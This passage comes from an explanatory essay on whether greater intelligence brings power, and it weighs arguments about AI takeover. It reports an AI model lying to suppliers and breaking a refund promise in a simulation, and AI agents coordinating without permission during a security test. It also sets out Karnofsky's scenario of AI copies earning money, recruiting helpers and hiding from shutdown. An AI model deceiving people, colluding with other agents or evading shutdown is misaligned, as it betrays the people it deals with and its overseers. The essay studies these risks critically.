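days, where e is the error in the starting information and E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose errors double every two days and E is 128 times e. The forecast then lasts 14 days. A forecaster with starting information 1,024 times as accurate gets 34 days. The thousandfold improvement has bought less than three weeks. Barak and Edelman do not claim that human affairs meet the formal definition of chaos, so this is an illustration of their idea and not a measurement.

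Barak and Edelman contrast engineers, lawyers and doctors, whose decisions have results that become clear fairly soon, with chief executives and politicians, who have to choose strategies that nobody can assess for years. They expect AI's advantage to be speed at processing large amounts of information, which they think IQ roughly measures in people. If that skill were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about 3 SDs above the mean. Swedish leaders score well below that, and below doctors. Companies might do better with cleverer bosses, but Barak and Edelman doubt that companies paying their bosses so much are overlooking better candidates.

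They also imagine two uses of AI in a company. In the first, an AI adviser recommends one decision at a time and explains each one, for example that selling at a loss will increase market share. In the second, an AI chief executive pursues a strategy like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only to someone who has followed thousands of lines of play. The directors could not check the strategy and would have to trust it for years, which they are unlikely to do.

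Training is another obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survive 1,000. A system rewarded only at the end of a long plan would have very little to learn from. Companies have made reinforcement learning work for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result quickly, but neither a computer nor a person can quickly check a ten-year strategy.

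The inference from leaders' scores is the weakest step. As a reader of the essay objected, selection on several traits would keep leaders' average score well below the top 0.1 per cent even if more intelligence always helped. The Swedish scores also seem to point the other way. The heads of larger companies, who presumably deal with more people and longer plans, score higher than the heads of small ones. Larger companies can also be choosier, so this pattern does not refute the argument about horizons, but it does not support it either.

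The division of jobs is doubtful too, because science plainly rewards intelligence and can have horizons as long as those in politics. Another reader pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it.

These objections do not affect the point about prediction, because it does not depend on test scores. If nobody can foresee the state of a country in ten years, a superintelligence probably can't either.

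### Headroom

Barak and Edelman's argument concerns one case of what Grace calls headroom, which is how far performance at a task can rise above the best human performance before it meets a limit. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because people already play it perfectly. Forks have little, because nearly all their value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end, so even a brilliant designer could not make one twice as good. Weather forecasting may also have little, because improvement quickly becomes too hard.

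Grace expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that machines would be far better at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind. She notices that she thinks about the economy with intuitions about flowing water, which suggests that a mind built for the purpose could do better. She also sees headroom where doing a task twice as fast is worth twice as much and thinking is the slow part. Overall, she guesses that the areas that matter have a lot of headroom, but she considers the question open.

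The blogger Curtis Yarvin is much surer that greater intelligence would add little. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, he argues that the smartest people alive already have most of the advantage that intelligence can give. A persuader can only use messages that the listener will act on, and a computer administrator will ignore anything that looks strange, however clever its author. Reasoning also cannot replace missing facts. If the emperor of China always wears a mask, a brilliant analyst might estimate the length of his nose from portraits of his relatives, but the emperor's doctor could measure it.

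Both limits are real, but either could be well above the human level. Hackenburg's participants responded to ordinary facts in ordinary language, and AI systems still changed their views more than any debater did. People can also miss what available facts imply. One of Yarvin's own readers mentioned a flaw in widely used software that went unnoticed for years, even though the code was on millions of computers and anyone could read it.

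Contests have a different kind of headroom. If two campaigns both improve their advertising, the improvements may cancel out. But one side can still beat the other by being slightly better, and it can keep doing so as long as it stays ahead. Grace counts contests as having plenty of headroom in this sense. An AI system in conflict with people could therefore gain an advantage by predicting better than they do, even if both predict badly.

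A small lead matters more when rivals compete more times. Suppose one side has a 52 per cent chance of winning each of several independent contests. It will win more than half of them about 62 per cent of the time over 100 contests, 89 per cent over 1,000, and almost always over 10,000. A financial trader can make 10,000 bets in a year. A politician faces a handful of decisive elections in a lifetime, and a general perhaps one decisive battle, so luck affects their results much more. If long-range prediction is impossible, nobody has a lead in it, and repetition does not help.

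A party can also do without long-range prediction if it reacts quickly. Drivers cross a city without forecasting the traffic because they watch the road and keep correcting. If errors double every two days, as in the earlier calculation, a party that takes new measurements and corrects its course daily will see its errors grow by about 40 per cent between corrections. If it does so monthly, they grow more than 30,000-fold, which makes its forecast worthless by the end of the month. Grace sketches a possible future in which autonomous AI systems have a substantial advantage over people with AI tools in rapidly changing strategic situations, while people with such tools still do most of the large, one-off work such as advanced science.

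The ability to react quickly is probably the best answer to Barak and Edelman, but it helps only with mistakes that show up soon and can still be corrected. A government cannot undo an invasion the morning after ordering it. Winning people's trust can take years, and a plotter may learn that an ally was false only when the plot fails. Reacting also requires the means to act, which a system without money or authority would first have to obtain.

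### Forecasting and running a business

ForecastBench, a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems and people estimate the probability of real-world events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A lower score is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI system. That is roughly the difference between giving 72 per cent and 68 per cent to whatever ends up happening. AI systems had already passed the general public, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

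A system that matched the superforecasters, who are among the best human forecasters, would still be some way from being able to outwit everyone. Tournaments can score only questions that have already resolved, so most of the evidence covers weeks or months. To test Barak and Edelman's claim, researchers would need to compare strong and weak forecasters over five or ten years and see whether the gap closes. Good forecasting also doesn't guarantee a person power, since most superforecasters are private citizens who forecast as a hobby.

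Running a business takes more than prediction, because the owner has to deal with suppliers and customers and handle the results of earlier decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model to give discounts, and it bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them for less than they had cost. Its weakness was partly social, since it was too accommodating when bargaining.

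Later models did better in a simulation. Andon Labs gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, and in February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average. The model had also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. So an AI system can pursue one aim through a year of simulated decisions, and it can lie and break promises along the way, as some ambitious people do. But running a vending machine takes little long-range strategy, and simulated suppliers and customers cannot warn one another about a cheat, take it to court or vote to shut it down.

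## Groups as the holders of intelligence and power

Most of the evidence so far compares individuals, such as Swedish conscripts, chess players and single AI systems. The last rival explanation is that the individual is the wrong unit to compare, because no one can build a semiconductor factory or conquer a continent alone. On this view, intelligence makes companies, armies and nations powerful, but gives much less power to the individuals who supply it.

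Barak and Edelman compare this to a result in computer science. Very simple machines can do only some calculations, but above a fairly low threshold of complexity, every machine can in principle do any calculation that the others can. Beyond that threshold, a system's limits depend essentially on its total resources rather than on how elaborate each part is. They suggest that language took humans past a similar threshold. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was cleverer.

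The comparison is limited because the result in computer science ignores time. A slow machine that could eventually match a fast one's results would still lose to it when speed matters.

### Whether groups have a general factor

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of its members. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, proposed that it has a general factor, like g in individuals. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, planning a shopping trip and typing a difficult text together. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in scores among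 the 40 groups in the first study and 44 per cent among the 152 groups in the second.

The factor also predicted success at new tasks. It correlated 0.52 with how well groups played draughts against a computer, and 0.28 with how well they designed and built a model house. But it correlated only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. It correlated 0.26 with members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups also scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation and if more of their members were women, who tend to do better on the eyes test.

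These findings suggest that ordinary people who listen to one another could outperform brilliant people who do not. However, with fewer than 200 groups, the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The 43 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds. If a group does k tasks, and every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor's share of the variance is

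share = r + (1 − r)/k

If scores on five tasks were uncorrelated, the first factor would still explain 20 per cent of the variance. An average correlation of 0.29 is enough to raise that share to 43 per cent.

Other researchers doubt that c is anything new. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reports three studies with 312 people in 106 groups. Members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores, and for all of the differences in the general factor in the last two studies combined. The studies found no benefit from equal turn-taking or having more women. But several of the group tasks closely resembled ordinary intelligence tests, which would make individual intelligence look more important than it is in most teamwork.

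Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples totalling 487 groups. They found that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks, and that low-effort groups might have inflated even that. A few groups that barely try will do badly on every task, which makes the tasks appear related even if they are unrelated among groups that make an effort.

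The original team answered with more data. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, with an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks. How a group's members worked together best predicted its score. This was about twice as important as their individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). The comparison favors measures of teamwork, though, because researchers take them while the group is working.

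All 22 studies came from the same team, and only about half had been published. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples from both sides of the dispute. Every attempt by the original team and its collaborators reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Rowe and colleagues still do not think the critics have won. The tasks in these studies are only loosely related to c, but they found the questions in a standard short IQ test just as loosely related to g.

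The original team has since revised its account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and now favour a hierarchy that includes three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. The type of task may matter too. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a single factor only for tasks with one right answer. For open-ended tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests, a group's performance on one task poorly predicted its performance on another. Governing a country consists largely of open-ended tasks, so even a well-established c might do little to explain which groups become powerful.

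### How much the members' ability matters

In the samples that Rowe and colleagues reviewed, the average IQ of a group's members correlated 0.10 with c in studies by the original team and 0.32 in independent ones. Average IQ correlated only 0.06 with performance on separate tasks, but that estimate comes from five samples, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.20. Three older meta-analyses, which included teams in real workplaces, found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and performance. Rowe and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.26, between c and performance, so there is little reason to think that c predicts a team's results much better than its members' IQs do.

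A smaller experiment points the same way. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and then collected their marks for university group assignments. Measures of individual and collective intelligence both correlated with the marks at between 0.40 and 0.47.

Skill at the task itself matters more than either. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, asked 1,200 people to assign students to rooms under constraints such as keeping two students apart. The researchers then formed 196 groups of three, with different mixes of skill and social perceptiveness, to solve similar problems. The members' average skill predicted a group's performance better than all the other characteristics combined. Groups that talked more may have found slightly better solutions, but the improvement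 did not make up for the extra time.

Groups can also do better than individuals without any discussion. Rowe and colleagues describe a study in which people who took a puzzle test online had an average IQ of 122. Taking the most common answer to each question among 12 people gave a score equivalent to an IQ of 145. Combining answers works because people make different mistakes, and adding people does not help if they all make the same ones. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 per cent.

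So a group's ability depends partly on that of its members, but a large group of ordinary people can still do things no genius could do alone. However, none of these experiments studied power. The teams were mostly small, worked for an hour or two, and could not recruit better members or buy out a rival.

### Nations

Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones, whose book *Hive Mind* (2015) argues that a nation's average test score matters far more for its income than a person's own score matters for theirs. In a 2010 paper, Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider estimated that one extra IQ point raises a person's wages by about 1 per cent. Between countries, one extra point in average IQ is associated with about 6 per cent more income per person. Over 15 points, the difference compounds to 16 per cent for a person and 140 per cent for a country. If intelligence causes these differences,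 most of its benefits go to other people, which would help to explain why very able individuals often have unremarkable careers.

Jones suggests several ways this could happen. People with higher scores tend to be more patient and to save more, and their savings pay for machinery that makes other workers more productive. They also seem to cooperate more. In 2008 Jones compared experiments at American universities in which pairs of students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to cheat each other. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT admissions test. Universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, but in a later experiment Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) separated people by their own test scores. The two groups cooperated at similar levels at first, but cooperation then rose among people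 with high scores and fell among those with low ones.

Another mechanism applies to products that a single mistake can ruin, such as microchips. If 20 workers each complete one step, and each does it correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of the products will work. Replacing one worker with someone who succeeds 99 per cent of the time raises output by 4 per cent, but replacing all 20 more than doubles it. A careful worker therefore adds much more to output when the other workers are also careful.

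Patel draws the same lesson from Richard Trevithick, the engineer who died poor. He argues that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain outcompete other countries and build an empire. This is plausible, but it is evidence about the number of engineers, which can rise without any change in a country's average test score.

The statistical evidence for Jones's claim is weaker than the mechanisms he proposes. Averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck, so the correlation Patel cites would be stronger among nations than among individuals even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else. The gap between 1 per cent and 6 per cent is better evidence, because averaging alone does not make the line steeper. But anything else that makes a country both richer and better at tests could also steepen it.

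Schools, nutrition and health are obvious possible causes of higher scores, and a richer country can afford more of all three. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Jones replies that East Asian countries already had high scores when they were poor. But North and South Korea show how much institutions can matter. Nobody has suggested that their populations differed much in ability when the country was divided in 1945, yet by most estimates South Koreans now have more than 20 times the income of North Koreans. If each IQ point went with 6 per cent more income, a gap that large would require a difference of about 50 points.

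The data on national IQ are also poor. The best-known collection, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries. They estimated the rest from the scores of similar or neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In a 2010 review, Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas stated their rules for including studies and estimated the average at about 82.

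International school tests are more reliable. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found in 2012 that, across 50 countries, student scores one SD higher were associated with about two percentage points more economic growth a year between 1960 and 2000. The tests measured skill in mathematics and science, which depends heavily on teaching. A nation's skills probably do affect its income more than a person's skills affect their own, but the sixfold figure is probably too high.

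### Corporations

If groups can be far more capable than any individual, superhuman agents already exist. Grace tests the argument for AI takeover by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, and those goals are hard to align with humanity's interests. A company that pursues only revenue might seem useful until it has enough influence to do serious harm. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so by the same reasoning they should gradually take control of the future. Yet few people consider them a threat to humanity's survival. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much unless its defenders can identify a relevant difference between corporations and AI systems.

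She mentions three possible differences: people can rein in corporations because corporations consist of people, corporations may not be intelligent enough, and they may not pursue their goals coherently. The first matters most for the question of power. A company cannot carry out a plan if its employees refuse. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Employees can also resign, leak documents or work badly, and they live in the society that the company would be harming.

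This restraint does not always work. The East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, took control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century and later ruled much of India. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Most of its soldiers were Indians, who could in principle have refused to fight for it. Many rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over the company's territories the following year, but by then the company had ruled for about a century. Corporations have sometimes taken over large societies, though none has taken over the world.

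The claim that corporations are not intelligent enough also has some support. They outperform individuals mainly on work that people can divide among themselves. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from strong young players. He won after four months. The game was hard for him, but combining thousands of weaker players did not produce one much better player. A single AI system could outperform people on problems that cannot be divided, which is an advantage no company has ever had.

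A company run entirely by AI systems would have no human employees who could refuse orders. The AI systems might still refuse if their training had made them unwilling to cause harm. But human employees differ from one another, and a few objectors may be enough to stop a plan. Copies of the same AI system are more likely to all object or all obey.

### Humanity with AI as the opponent

An AI takeover can look harder if groups hold power, because an AI system would have to defeat a human society with AI of its own, not just one person. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI systems and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect most of AI's benefits to come from systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, and the human-led firm could use those systems too. The firm without people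 would have an edge only in long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect greater intelligence to help least.

They also expect AI to strengthen defences. For example, systems that write code could help people produce far more software that is mathematically proven secure, which would protect against both human criminals and hostile machines.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think human ability grows with technology, including AI, rather than staying at a fixed level that machines will one day pass. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which people can limit by restricting its permissions, monitoring it, and keeping the means to stop it.

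They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since come close to the best human forecasters, so the first prediction may turn out to be wrong. The persuasion experiments did not really test the second, because giving away part of a £1 bonus costs people almost nothing.

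This argument depends on people continuing to add something to the team. Barak and Edelman themselves point out that people no longer do so in chess. In the mid-2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the program playing by itself, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help. People might remain useful for longer in business and politics, where others trust them and they hold legal authority. But if rivals act within seconds, a company that waits for a person to approve each decision will fall behind, and it may stop requiring human approval.

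People also need AI systems that stay loyal to them. If they defend themselves with copies of the same system that threatens them, those copies may share its aims or cooperate with it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission during a security test in July. Companies and governments also compete, and some of them might help an AI system for their own advantage, as the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés.

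### The argument from numbers

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to show how much a society can do that an individual cannot. Building the atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. She argues that expecting a system slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

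Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that copying could supply that factor. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will only ever be about as capable as people. Training such a system would take much more computing than running it. Suppose, roughly in line with the estimates he used, that training took 10^30 operations and running one copy took 10^14 a second. The computing needed for training could then run copies for

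10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

in total, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That would be a workforce nearly as large as the population of the United States, even if none of its members were a genius.

Karnofsky thinks that that many copies of an AI system could defeat humanity if they worked together towards their own ends. They could earn money, buy more computers to run more copies, hire or persuade people to help them, and find places where nobody could switch them off. They might also learn faster than any human society, because people have to teach each other skills slowly, while copies can share what they learn by exchanging notes or updating the numbers that determine how they all behave. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns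 it.

In this argument, power no longer depends on exceptional individual intelligence, so the fact that physicists have little power does not count against it. But the argument assumes that the copies share a goal that conflicts with human interests and are free to pursue it. Grace asks how much of the world's thinking AI systems will do, and how much of that will serve their own ends instead of their assigned tasks. If most copies are writing software for customers who check the results, a workforce of 300 million may have little time to plan a takeover. If AI's share of the thinking grows over decades, people will also have time to learn how to deal with attempts to seize power.

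Numbers also help less when workers have to wait for one another. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence, N equally fast workers can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one. When s is 5 per cent, the limit is 20 times as fast, even with 300 million workers. Copies that think faster than people can speed up some of the sequential steps too, but not those that involve growing cells, building a factory or waiting for a court to rule. Human societies face the same limit, so the formula does not show that people would win. It shows that a population of copies as large as a nation would not finish every project in an afternoon.

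### Whether many AI agents outperform one

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems gain from working in groups. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal tests of research. The comparison was uneven, however, because the group processed several times as much text. On a related test of finding obscure information online, the amount of text agents processed accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in their performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra computing rather than cooperation.

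*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and groups similar computing budgets. It covered 180 combinations of AI models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide into separate parts, a group with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Groups tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the problems. When agents worked without checking one another, errors multiplied about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator.

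Experiments with larger projects in early 2026 ran into problems familiar from human organisations. The software company Cursor had 20 AI agents of equal status work on the same code. They did only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. The company then made some agents planners and others workers, which allowed hundreds to work on one project.

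In February, Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system. At one stage all 16 copies found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work, so they achieved no more than one copy would have. They made progress again only after the researcher had them work on different parts of the problem.

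The copies' similarity was a handicap here, as it is when voters all make the same mistake. It would be an advantage in a conspiracy, where human plotters have to worry that one of them wants something different. But even if the copies never betrayed one another, they would still have to divide the work and catch one another's errors, and agents in 2025 and early 2026 did both unreliably without a coordinator. That could change quickly, since Cursor went from 20 agents obstructing one another to hundreds working together by reorganising them, without needing a more intelligent model.
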